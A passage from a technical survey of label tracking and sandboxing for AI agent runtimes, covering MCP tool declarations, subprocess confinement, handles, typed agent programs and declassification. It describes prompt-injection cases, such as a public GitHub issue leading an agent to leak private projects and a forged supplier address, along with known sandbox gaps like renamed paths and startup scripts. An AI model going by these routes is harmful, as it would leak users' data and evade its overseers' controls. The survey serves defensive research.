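Like HiStar and Flume, these trackers have to give a program's output the labels of everything the program has read. That works for the converter but not for search tools. A developer's agent might use the command grep to search an entire disk for a word. Grep opens every file it can, including those that contain secrets, but prints only the matching lines. The tracker has to label the output as secret even if every match came from a public file. Sistla and colleagues traced 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms to such reads, and consider the problem a fundamental limit of monitoring system calls.

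The agent runtime is the hardest case because it reads from many sources and passes its labels to every program it starts. The variables in FIDES don't help because they are in the runtime's own memory, so the kernel would still label the whole runtime as untrusted.

Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess to clear accumulated labels. They don't explain how this fits with the rule that a child inherits its parent's labels. If the runtime can shed a label just by starting a new program, doing so is a form of declassification and needs the same authority as any other.

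A better design would have the kernel track subprocesses and the runtime track the values it handles itself. The runtime would pass the command's label to the kernel when it starts a program, and get a file's label from the kernel when it reads the file. This requires trusting the runtime to report labels correctly, whereas Agent-Warden treats the whole agent application as untrusted.

Tether already works partly in this way. It traces each command separately and keeps one label for the model's context, so the runtime's own reads don't taint every program it starts. But its context label has the same weakness as the basic planner's. Even a harmless message from the converter would block an email to an address the user typed. Hiding the message in a variable, as FIDES does, would let that email through and still block one to an address from table.csv.

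## How can a runtime limit what an unseen subprocess can do to its labels?

Kernel tracking requires administrator rights and, for most of the systems above, a Linux computer. A runtime without these has to label a subprocess's output without observing the subprocess. For the labels to be sound, the runtime's lists R(f) and W(f) must still include everything that the program f reads and writes. The runtime can rely on someone to declare what belongs on the lists, or restrict the program so that it can't read or write anything that isn't on them. It can also keep sensitive text away from the program, or replace the program with code whose effects it can check.

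### Declarations in the Model Context Protocol

Most current declarations are for tools that use MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that reads a GitHub project. The application that runs the agent, called the host, starts one client for each server, and the client forwards tool calls to the server and returns the results. The host can therefore use a tool without having its code.

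A server can describe each tool with four yes-or-no hints:

| Hint | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite things | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call has no further effect | No |
| Open world | The tool deals with outside parties | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog says that many servers provide no hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. It also warns that a server can describe a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. Clients should therefore not rely on hints from untrusted servers, and should use network controls or a sandbox when they need a guarantee.

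Microsoft extends MCP so that clients put labels in a metadata field of each tool call and servers return labels with the result. For a server that doesn't support this, Microsoft provides a gateway, a program between client and server that adds the labels. Someone has to prepare the gateway for each tool by describing the format of the tool's results, writing a short Python function that computes the result's labels from the arguments' labels, and choosing a policy. The Python function is a summary, like TaintDroid's method profiles.

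A tool that supports labels can improve on a fixed summary by basing its labels on the sources it consulted in each call. For example, GitHub's server uses the same tool to read files from public and private projects, but labels each file according to which kind of project it came from.

These declarations are reliable only if the tool is. Kolluri and colleagues state that their system and earlier ones, including FIDES, RTBAS and CaMeL, assume the tools' code is trusted.

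### Who writes the declaration for a shell?

Microsoft includes shell commands among the tools that should pass labels from arguments to results, but its detailed examples are all MCP tools. A shell is much harder to summarise than a function that posts a message, because the function always does roughly the same thing, while a shell command can do anything the user's account can do. The accurate MCP hints for a shell are that it is not read-only, may be destructive, is not idempotent and is open-world. These are the default values, so setting them gives the runtime no new information.

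A developer could instead write a summary for each program the shell might start. TaintDroid's summaries of Android's native functions were incomplete, and a coding agent also runs scripts it has just written. Only the agent could summarize those scripts before they run, and an attacker may be influencing the agent.

It is tempting to declare the shell's output trusted, because test results would otherwise keep blocking the agent's work. The effect of this mistake depends on how the runtime combines the declaration with the other labels. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a tool's declared integrity replaces the combined label of its inputs, according to Microsoft's documentation. *SPA*, which checks an agent's plan before running it, joins the two instead:

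label of the result = label of the context ⊔ labels of the arguments ⊔ declared label of the tool

The table shows the result for a shell that someone has wrongly declared trusted.

| Command | File the program reads | Declaration replaces | Declaration joins | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | None | T | T | T |
| U | None | T | U | U |
| T | notes.txt (U) | T | T | U |

With the replacing rule, the wrong declaration is worse than no declaration, because it removes a label that the runtime already had and so endorses the data by accident. The joining rule can only raise a label, so it is safer for tools like the shell. The replacing rule is useful for a database lookup that returns trusted records whatever the search term, but a developer should declare that kind of exception explicitly. Neither rule helps with the converter, because notes.txt is a hidden input.

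When a developer hasn't declared a tool, *APPA* (2026) labels the tool's results Unknown, which has no position between trusted and untrusted. Any check that passes with some labels unknown would also have passed with the full labels. The runtime therefore doesn't treat a missing declaration as a judgement that the tool is safe.

*Agent libOS* (2026) has each operation declare whether data moves in, out, both or neither. The host keeps the list of trusted destinations, and the model can't declare a shell or a web address trusted in a tool call. This removes one way for an attacker to influence a declaration. But Agent libOS enforces its rules only where data passes through the runtime, so it doesn't cover a file that a command opens directly.

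### SAMOS

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, a gateway that simplifies declarations by labeling tools instead of data. Each tool gets two labels, each high or low, one for the confidentiality of what it reads and one for the places it writes to. The gateway also keeps a session label and updates it after each tool call.

Ntousakis tested SAMOS on an attack that uses a public GitHub issue to make an agent copy details from the owner's private projects into a public one. Reading the public issue sets the session to low. SAMOS then blocks the agent from reading a private project, which is high. The attack fails before the agent has anything to leak, but the same rule also stops a user from comparing a public project with a private one for legitimate reasons.

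The GitHub tool that reads files also shows the limits of labeling tools, because it can read both public and private projects and no single label fits both. Ntousakis suggests that either the tool should report the confidentiality of what it has read or the developer should split it into two tools. A shell can't be cleanly split this way. If the administrator labels the shell's reads as high confidentiality, the rule in the GitHub test would refuse every shell command after the agent has read a public page. If the label is low, SAMOS misses any private file that a command opens.

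SAMOS wouldn't stop the forged supplier address in either case, because its two labels cover only confidentiality, and both the page and the address are public. Ntousakis names manual labeling as the main limitation. The evaluation tests only this one attack.

A July 2026 change to MCP may also cause problems for gateways that keep one label per session. SAMOS starts a session when a client connects to a server, but Anthropic describes the new version of MCP as a series of independent requests and responses. These gateways now need another way to recognise which requests belong together. Microsoft's labels avoid this problem because they are sent with each request.

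SAMOS's second set of declarations is more promising for subprocesses. A tool can list the files, network addresses, environment variables, programs and software libraries it needs. Ntousakis suggests turning this list into restrictions on the container that runs the tool. A tool that needs an undeclared file would then fail, so the runtime would not have to trust the declaration.

### Confining the converter

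A **sandbox** is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. People normally use one to limit damage, but it can also make labels correct. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a paper on training agents to use the command line, gives a compact specification. Let P be a process together with all its descendants, D its working folder and L a list of files that it may only read. The sandbox guarantees

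writes(P) ⊆ D

reads(P) ⊆ D ∪ L

net(P) = ∅

The last line means P has no network access. In the paper, the runtime enforces the first two lines with Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a process and its descendants can use. The runtime also sets a time limit and then kills the whole group of processes, so no background job continues after the agent's turn.

If the runtime sets R(f) = D ∪ L and W(f) = D, the program can't read or write any file outside the lists. It may read less than the sandbox allows, but that only makes the label stricter than necessary. The runtime must also close channels the three conditions don't cover, such as inherited environment variables and pipes to programs that are already running.

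For step 3 of the supplier example, the sandbox could look like this:

| What the converter can reach | Access | Label |
|---|---|---|
| notes.txt | Read | U |
| The converter, its libraries and its standard settings | Read and run | T |
| An empty folder called out | Read and write | – |
| Other files, other programs and the network | None | – |

The runtime then does the following:

1. It joins the label of the command with the labels of all the exposed files: T ⊔ U ⊔ T = U.
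2. It starts the converter with a clean set of environment variables.
3. When the converter exits, the runtime kills any process that the converter has left behind.
4. It copies table.csv out of the folder and labels it U. The printed message and the exit status also get the label U.

The email check in step 5 now sees an untrusted recipient and stops the email. The runtime hasn't observed a single read or write.

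The empty folder solves the problem with W(f) described earlier, in which the runtime may relabel files that the program didn't change. Everything in the folder is new, so the runtime can give all of it the same label. If the converter has to add rows to an existing table, the runtime must place a copy in the sandbox and include the old table's label in the join.

A sandbox's biggest advantage over a declaration is that it keeps the labels correct when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose the converter needs a second file that nobody listed. With a declaration, the converter reads the file anyway and the label may be wrong. In a sandbox, the converter can't find the file, so it fails and the user gets an error message.

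The runtime can let the model choose which files to expose to the subprocess, because leaving out a file makes the program fail and adding one can raise the output's label but not lower it. The runtime looks up the files' labels itself and includes the command's label, in case untrusted text influenced the model's choice.

The label's precision depends on how much the sandbox exposes. If the user runs the converter on their own price list and exposes nothing else untrusted, the result is labelled T. If the runtime exposes the whole project folder, including notes.txt and a file of passwords, everything the converter produces is labelled untrusted and secret. Kernel tracking would be more precise here because it bases the label on the files the program read, whereas confinement has to base it on all the files the program could have read.

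### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends specific controls for sandboxing coding agents. The table lists some of these controls and the gaps in label tracking that each one closes.

| Control | NVIDIA's advice | Gap in label tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network access only to known, safe destinations | Mandatory | Downloads and uploads |
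| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Changed files elsewhere |
| Block all writes to the agent's configuration files | Mandatory | Code that runs later, outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Unlisted data and settings |
| Keep secrets out of the agent's environment | Recommended | Inherited passwords and keys |
| Clear out old sandboxes | Recommended | Data left from earlier tasks |
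| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Escape through a flaw in the shared kernel |

NVIDIA ranks these controls by how well they prevent serious attacks. That ranking is sensible for its purpose, but label tracking also needs the restriction on reads to be mandatory. With only the controls NVIDIA makes mandatory, the converter could still read a private file anywhere on the computer and copy it into table.csv.

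Even an approved network destination is both a source and a sink. If tests may download packages from a public site, the runtime should treat the site as an untrusted input and label the results accordingly. Blocking all network access avoids this but rules out many ordinary development tasks.

NVIDIA wants the user to approve each exception separately, because a single approval covering many runs is too weak. An exception also changes the list of inputs, so the runtime has to recalculate the label.

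### What a sandbox doesn't cover

Sandbox rules usually apply to paths, the names programs use to find files. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a path doesn't identify a file. A file can have a second name that the rule doesn't mention, or somebody can move it into a folder that the program may read. The paper therefore recommends testing every denied path by renaming, moving and linking to the file. Copying the listed inputs into a new folder before each command avoids much of this problem, but is slow for a large project.

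A sandboxed program can also leave behind a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, such as a startup script. The first program breaks no rule, but the file it wrote runs with more access than it had. This is why NVIDIA blocks writes to configuration files even if the user would approve them. Labeling the script would also help, provided the runtime checks the label before running the script.

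According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands it wraps and their child processes, but not local MCP servers or hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points. Claude Code may also retry a command outside the sandbox, with the user's approval or under an existing rule that allows it. A runtime that bases its labels on confinement has to give a worst-case label to the output of any command that runs outside the sandbox.

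Retries outside the sandbox are needed because, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* notes, a tool with its own sandbox fails inside another one, so the agent has to run it outside. The delay from sandboxing is a smaller problem, since a sandbox adds tens of milliseconds to each command and a long list of rules adds about 14 milliseconds more.

### Handles in place of text

A runtime can also keep data out of the agent's reach. Liu's HCP runtime does this with **handles**, which are names for data that the runtime stores. Handles extend the idea behind FIDES's variables to transfers between tools.

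Liu tested the limits of this protection with a note containing personal data and a destination the agent was allowed to write to. HCP blocked the agent from sending the note by handle, because the destination didn't accept personal data, but allowed the same text as an ordinary argument once the agent had read the note.

Sealed reads are the stricter setting, in which the agent can't open its handles. The agent could then send only the handle's name as an ordinary argument. Sealed reads also blocked a legitimate request to show the note to the user.

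Liu then ran the same kinds of test with real MCP servers. For comparison, the table includes a session budget, which restricts what the agent may send after it has read something sensitive, much like a context label.

| Task | Permission check on each call | Session budget | Handles or sealed reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a secret to a web address | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret the agent already knew | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
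| Save a secret in a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Save a secret that has no label or a wrong one | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

Handles preserve much more legitimate work than the session budget does, but only the budget stops the agent from leaking a secret it already has. The budget blocks all sending, so it doesn't need to detect the secret. The last row shows that none of these mechanisms can correct a bad source label.

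Liu also built an independent access-control system with the same handles, and it gave identical results in every row. This suggests that the protection comes from the handles and the checks rather than from HCP's particular design. The tests used prescribed sequences of calls, so they show what each mechanism allows but not how often an agent would try it. HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds or less to a file copy that took 2.3 milliseconds.

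Handles are harder to use with a subprocess, because a program like the converter needs the actual text. If the runtime writes the text to an ordinary file, the agent can read the file and the protection ends.

A runtime could combine handles with confinement. It would put the text that the notes handle refers to into the converter's sandbox, run the converter, and store table.csv behind a new handle labeled U. The agent could then pass the table to another tool without seeing it, and the runtime would still treat the supplier's address as untrusted if the agent tried to use it as a recipient.

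### Programs with checked effects

Hidden inputs can't occur if the agent writes in a language that doesn't allow them. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes programs in Haskell, where a function's type records the effects it may have, such as reading a file. The paper's system, ELBA, prompts the model for a program of a particular type and checks the type before running anything. If the check fails, ELBA returns the error to the model, which tries again.

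Suppose the agent writes its own converter for the supplier's notes, with the type

Text → Table

A function of this type takes text and returns a table. It can't open a file, start a program or use the network, so its argument is its only outside input. The table's label is the label of the text joined with the label of the context in which the agent wrote the code.

ELBA takes its labels from LIO, a Haskell library. LIO keeps a current label that rises as the program reads data, like the basic planner's context label. A program can also run part of its work separately and receive the result as a labeled value, which it can pass on without reading it. The separate part resembles a quarantined model, except that it can use tools as far as its own label permits. An agent in ELBA can also read a result and write a new program in response, which CaMeL's privileged model cannot do.

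Another library lets a program open a file only if it holds a token for that file's folder, and the program can pass a narrower token to a sub-agent. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with an operating-system sandbox, which fixes the set of permitted folders for the whole process.

A proof shows that any property Haskell's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call an agent, provided that ELBA checks all the generated code. The proof relies on a safe subset of Haskell, because the full language has functions that bypass the type system. It also assumes that the developer's libraries label outside data correctly.

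Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on the 21 Slack tasks in AgentDojo with four recent models. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL completed 13 to 17.

The models resisted every attack in the benchmark on their own, so the researchers simulated a worst case in which a compromised sub-agent always follows the attacker's instructions. In this simulation, 16–42% of attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded in 2,940 runs with them. However, task completion fell from 67–76% to 40–48% when policies were on. The models had little trouble writing valid Haskell, needing about one retry for every eight runs. Overall, ELBA took roughly three times as long as CaMeL.

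These results don't cover the tasks that cause most of the trouble with subprocesses. An agent can write a small converter in Haskell, but it can't rewrite a compiler or a project's entire test suite. A developer could give ELBA an operation that starts an outside program, but the operation would need a declared label for its output, which would bring back the problem with summaries. Zhou and colleagues don't say what share of ordinary shell commands ELBA could replace, and they regard their method as a complement to sandboxes.

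### Running shell commands without a shell

Coding agents already know how to write shell commands, so another option is to accept those commands but restrict what they can mean. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, presents a design called ShellPlan, which works as follows:

1. It translates the command into a structured plan that lists each program, its arguments and any files that receive output. If the command uses a feature ShellPlan doesn't support, it asks the user.
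2. It checks every part of the plan against the policy. For 20 common utilities, such as grep and sort, it has a specification of the permitted options.
3. It fills in variables and file-name patterns, then checks the arguments again.
4. It starts each program directly, without passing any text to a shell.

The programs that run are therefore exactly those in the plan. Li proves this and also proves that the specified utilities write only to destinations the plan permits, apart from a few known temporary and index files. The second proof assumes that programs and settings outside the workspace are trustworthy and that each utility behaves according to its specification. Li tested the second assumption on 1,213 command options and found no errors in how the specifications handle them.

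The share of commands that ShellPlan can handle varies greatly between collections.

| Collection | Commands | Accepted by ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Test set of read-only commands | 161 | 149 (93%) |
| Read-only steps by agents on SWE-bench Verified | 456 | 343 (75%) |
| Read-only steps by OpenHands agents | 108 | 0 |
| NL2Bash, a general collection | 1,523 | 434 (28%) |

The share for agents is zero because the OpenHands agents began every command by changing to the project's folder with `cd`, which ShellPlan doesn't support. `cd` and a command that numbers lines account for 90% of the rejected agent steps. Li considers both easy to add, so the share could rise considerably.

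ShellPlan doesn't track labels. Its guarantees limit which programs run and which files change, but Li explicitly excludes the confidentiality of files that an authorised command reads, and label tracking needs that guarantee too. A runtime could add a label rule to each utility's specification, for example that sorted output gets the label of the sorted file. Writing these rules would be practical for 20 utilities with known options, and much easier than writing one for the whole shell.

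However, the 20 don't include the converter. They also leave out Python, build tools and test runners, which take up much of a coding agent's tool time. ShellPlan either refers these programs to the user or runs them without the guarantee on their effects, so the runtime still has to confine them or give their output a worst-case label.

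## What does it cost to label everything a subprocess touches as untrusted?

The simplest sound way to handle hidden inputs is for the runtime to label everything a subprocess writes as untrusted if the subprocess may have read untrusted data. The drawback is over-tainting, which gets worse with every later step that uses the output.

### A build with one downloaded file

Suppose a project has 2,000 source files. The user's team wrote 1,999 of them, and the agent downloaded the other from a public website. A build command turns each source file into one output file, so only one output depends on the download. The runtime treats the build as a single program that has read an untrusted file, so it labels all 2,000 outputs U, 1,999 of them unnecessarily.

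The agent then runs the tests. A test that uses ten random outputs has a 1 in 200 chance of using the affected one, but the runtime labels every test result U. When the agent reads the results, its context label rises to U. If 12 of its remaining actions, such as committing the code and replying to bug reports, need a trusted context, the user has to approve all 12.

Many builds start a separate compiler process for each file, so a kernel tracker could mark fewer outputs by tracking each process separately, though how many fewer depends on its rules. Agent-Warden marks a parent process when a marked child exits, and new children inherit the mark. Suppose the build compiles one file at a time and the downloaded file is number 500. When its compiler exits, the build program is marked and passes the mark to the next 1,500 compilers, so 1,501 outputs end up marked, compared with one if there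 were no exit rule.

Cui and colleagues point out that if the original parent has already exited, the exit rule may mark a system process such as systemd instead. Since systemd starts many of a computer's services, the mark could spread to programs unrelated to the agent.

Builds often finish by combining the outputs into one program. That program contains code from the downloaded file, so U is its correct label. A more precise tracker wouldn't reduce the number of approvals the user has to give for actions that depend on it.

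### Why a label can't recover by itself

*APPA* works out mathematically what happens to a context label over a long session. Its labels have two parts, a set R of people who may read the data and a trust level t. When data labeled (R′, t′) enters a context labeled (R, t), the new context label is

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

This operation serves the same purpose as the join. APPA writes it as ∧ because, like PACT, it puts the least restricted label at the top.

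The first result is called "collapse". If a session starts with the label L₀ and takes in data labeled a₁ to aₙ, its label is

L₀ ∧ a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₙ

The proof is by induction. Each new item adds one more set to the intersection and one more value to the minimum, and neither result depends on order or grouping. The session's whole history therefore reduces to a single running label. Everything the agent has read affects that label, no matter how long ago the agent read it or whether it still uses it.

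The second result is that the label can only fall, and only a limited number of times. A label's score can be defined as its number of readers plus the rank of its trust level, counting from zero. Every change to the label removes a reader or lowers the trust level, so the score drops by at least 1. With n users and m trust levels, the label can fall at most n + m − 1 times, or six times with five users and two trust levels.

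A few reads can severely restrict a session. Suppose the agent reads a personnel file open to Ann and Bob, a finance file open to Bob and Carol, and an untrusted public forum post. The label is now ({Bob}, untrusted), so the agent can send what it knows only to Bob and can't do anything that needs a trusted context. A session that reads only trusted, public data would keep its starting label, so the propositions don't mean that every long session becomes this restricted. But long sessions tend to involve more kinds of data, and *APPA* also proves that no further reading can unblock a refused release, such as one to Carol, because reads never add anyone to R.

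### Branching before a risky read

APPA's remedy is to do the risky reading in a separate copy of the conversation:

1. Before a tool runs, APPA uses the tool's declaration to predict the context label that the call would produce.
2. If the label would fall, the agent can accept this or open a branch, which starts with a copy of the conversation and the same label.
3. Whatever the agent reads in the branch lowers only the branch's label.
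4. The agent can discard the branch, which leaves the main label unchanged, or return a value from it.

A value returned from a branch normally keeps its label. To avoid this, the main conversation can fix a format before the branch reads anything untrusted. The format may allow yes-or-no answers, numbers within set limits and choices from a list, but no free text. In one example, the branch reads a public issue and returns a ticket number, a severity and a component name. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, as with the typed answers in FIDES, so whoever deploys APPA has to decide whether to trust the answer.

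The agent must open the branch before the risky read, because a branch opened afterwards inherits the lowered label. This is awkward for subprocesses, since APPA can predict that a shell command will read an untrusted file only if somebody has declared that read. With a worst-case declaration for the shell, every command would need a branch.

Discarding a branch also doesn't undo changes outside the conversation. If the agent runs the build in a branch and then discards the branch, the 2,000 output files stay on the disk. They are harmless to the main conversation only if they keep their labels or if the runtime confined the build and deletes the build's folder.

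### How much work branching saves

*APPA* reports tests with three models on two benchmarks. Bench-Corp, which the APPA team wrote, has 20 office scenarios involving personnel files, finance records and email. APPA completed 87–91% of the tasks and stopped every attack in 600 runs. With its policies opened up, it completed about as many tasks, but 30–38% of attacks succeeded.

The loss in completed tasks was larger on AgentThreatBench, an outside benchmark of 24 tasks. APPA again stopped every attack, in 720 runs, but it completed only 64–77% of the tasks, compared with 83–98% for an undefended agent. Much of this gap comes from the scoring of three tasks, which APPA usually failed because its correct answer lacked the exact phrase required. These failures lowered its completion rate by about 12 percentage points.

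The most useful test of the cost of falling labels kept the same policy on Bench-Corp but removed parts of the recovery system. Each version ran 200 times with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Version of APPA | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.0% | 0 |
| Without branches | 56.5% | 0 |
| Without suggested remedies after a refusal | 35.0% | 0 |

Blocking alone was just as secure but far less useful. The gap in usefulness would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the team designed the scenarios to exercise these mechanisms. The office systems were simulated, so the results don't cover files left behind by a build.

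Two configurations of FIDES did much worse on Bench-Corp, completing 36–46% of tasks and letting 26–35% of attacks succeed. Their policies left out several of the benchmark's rules, such as exactly who may receive a message, so this comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself.

### Labels that spread between agents

Dividing the work among several agents gives each one its own context, which should slow the spread of labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far this can go. They used a simulator with no language model. Each task is a graph of tool calls, with an arrow wherever one call needs another's output, and each call belongs to one agent. Some calls introduce a sensitive label. An agent keeps the highest label it has encountered, even if it was only passing a message along, and nothing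 ever removes a label. The measure of lost utility is

calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label ÷ all calls

If a single agent makes 20 calls and one of them, at a random position, is sensitive, that call and every later one count toward the loss, so the average loss is 52.5% of calls. With four sensitive calls at random positions, it is 84%.

The simulations compared several arrangements of five agents with an ideal one, in which two agents are linked only if the task requires them to exchange data. With four sensitive calls out of 20, a star, which routes everything through a coordinator, lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal, a hierarchy about 4 more and a ring about 3 more. A mesh, which links every pair of agents, matched the ideal. Across nine arrangements, those with denser links lost less (correlation −0.96), because agents with direct links don't need to send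 messages through other agents, which would pick up the labels.

Using more agents also reduced the loss, but it adds links to monitor, from 10 in a mesh of five agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. Concentrating the sensitive calls in a few agents helped in every arrangement. For a coding project, this suggests giving builds and downloads to one agent and commits to another.

Rearranging agents has limited value, though. When four of 20 calls are sensitive, every arrangement loses at least 20% of calls, so the extra 5 percentage points that a star loses compared with the ideal are a modest part of the total. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to remove labels. Their measure counts every call under a sensitive label as lost, even if the policy would allow it, so it is pessimistic in that respect.

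### Planning around the labels

A runtime can also reduce the number of approvals by letting the model plan around the labels, as PRUDENTIA does. Before opening a hidden variable, the model has to explain why it needs the text and list the actions it plans to take next. If none of those actions needs a trusted context, the model can open the variable without involving the user.

Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would need approval across all the AgentDojo tasks an agent completed, and the share of tasks it completed without any approval. These are the results for GPT-5:

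| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| One context label | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 72.7% |

PRUDENTIA needed roughly one approval for every eleven tasks it completed, while FIDES needed one for every two. PRUDENTIA needs a capable model to achieve this. With GPT-4o, it needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without help. It also used more tokens, costing about 4 to 6 cents per task with GPT-4o, compared with about 1 cent or less for a plain context label.

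In the build example, a planner like this could reply to the bug reports before running the build. It couldn't move the commit ahead of the build, because the build is meant to check the code first.

### Who may remove a label

When planning isn't enough, someone has to authorise an exception by endorsing untrusted data or declassifying secret data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes doing this securely as a longstanding challenge. Existing systems differ in who may authorise exceptions and how much one decision covers.

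In ActPlane, whoever wrote a rule may clear its labels within their own policy domain and the domains below it. An agent can therefore clear labels it introduced itself, but not safety labels it inherited from a user or administrator. Zheng and colleagues translated 607 policies, none of which used this feature. They say it is meant for long sessions, which their data didn't include, so its usefulness is untested.

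APPA's exceptions are narrower. Each approval covers one exact tool call and leaves the context label unchanged, so the next call needs its own approval. A fixed rule, a person or another model can give the approval, within limits set in advance. *Agent libOS* similarly ties each release to a particular sender, destination and content, and to the versions of the sources.

PRUDENTIA's endorsements cover more, because they change the label of the text itself. The user has to approve less often, but if they overlook an injected instruction in an endorsed email, every later action that relies on the email is exposed. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out declassification. They prefer to have the user approve each release of private information, because whether it's all right to share depends heavily on the situation.

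An attacker may also try to get the agent to endorse the attacker's own text. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, the result of an endorsement stays untrusted if untrusted data influenced the decision to endorse. Endorsement also can't make secret data public.

### Approving the output of an unobserved program

A user who is asked to approve the commit after the build has little evidence to go on. The runtime can report that an untrusted file may have influenced 2,000 outputs, but it can't identify which ones or show how. Most people can't read compiled code, so they can't check the outputs themselves. A user who approves is therefore mostly relying on the agent's good behaviour, even though the label was supposed to make that unnecessary.

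It would be better to ask the user before the build, when they have one source file to inspect instead of 2,000 outputs. If they endorse it, the ordinary propagation rule labels everything T. The runtime should apply the endorsement only to that version of the file. A signature from a known maintainer could support the decision, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a signature establishes where something came from, not that it is safe.

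For short values, the runtime can look for independent evidence instead. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that endorses a value from a web page if it matches the user's request, the trusted model's existing knowledge, or an approved source. For the supplier email, a runtime could compare the address in table.csv with a company's list of approved suppliers. This check doesn't depend on the address's history, so it works even though nobody observed the converter. The output of a new build usually has no such reference to check against.

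### Starting a fresh process

Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess to clear accumulated labels. This makes the agent useful again, but it's safe only if nothing from the old process reaches the new one. A command-line argument or an environment variable could carry untrusted text across without its label.

*APPA* instead makes every branch inherit its parent's label, because starting a branch with a clean label would let confidential data escape its restrictions. A runtime could safely give a new process a clean label if the process runs a fixed command from the user on clean inputs. But an agent's next command usually depends on what it has just read, in which case the old label still applies.

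### Would users put up with it?

Tether provides the best evidence that they might. It labels files just as cautiously, yet Sistla and colleagues found that it wrongly blocked only 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. These tuned results, discussed earlier, are probably optimistic. The rate also depends on how many files start with a restrictive label. In the paper's main example, one file is sensitive and all the others are public.

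Labeling should also be compared with asking before every consequential action, as many agents already do. The GPT-5 results suggest that tracking labels can replace most of those questions. In a simulation in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), human review triggered by taint labels caused 0.57 interruptions per harmless task and lowered completion by only 0.8%. It cut the success rate of one class of attack from 23.1% to 8.7%. But these results depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave, and the remaining harm rose when the simulation assumed that reviewers get tired.

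The main argument against labeling everything untrusted is fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see too many security prompts start approving them without thinking. Tracking then still slows users down but no longer protects them much, so it is understandable if they switch it off. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls a single label for a whole session "unusable", because one excerpt from an untrusted web page restricts everything the agent remembers from that session. The TaintDroid researchers gave up on labeling the SIM card number because the label spread too far.

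Finer labels would partly solve this problem. AgentKernel labels each item in memory separately. *MemLineage* (2026) compared a context label with checks on individual arguments in four sensitive workloads. The context label had to block every action in a context that mixed trusted and untrusted data, while the argument checks allowed the legitimate actions and still blocked the attacker's values. But per-item labels and argument checks both require information about which source contributed to which item, and a subprocess that nobody observed doesn't provide it.

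No published study appears to have counted how many users turn label tracking off. The blanket rule seems tolerable for an agent that occasionally runs a converter on a file from the web, but much less so for a coding agent, because software projects routinely download packages. If each package counts as untrusted, so does nearly every build. Unless somebody endorses the packages in advance, the label will almost always be U, and users will have good reason to ignore it.
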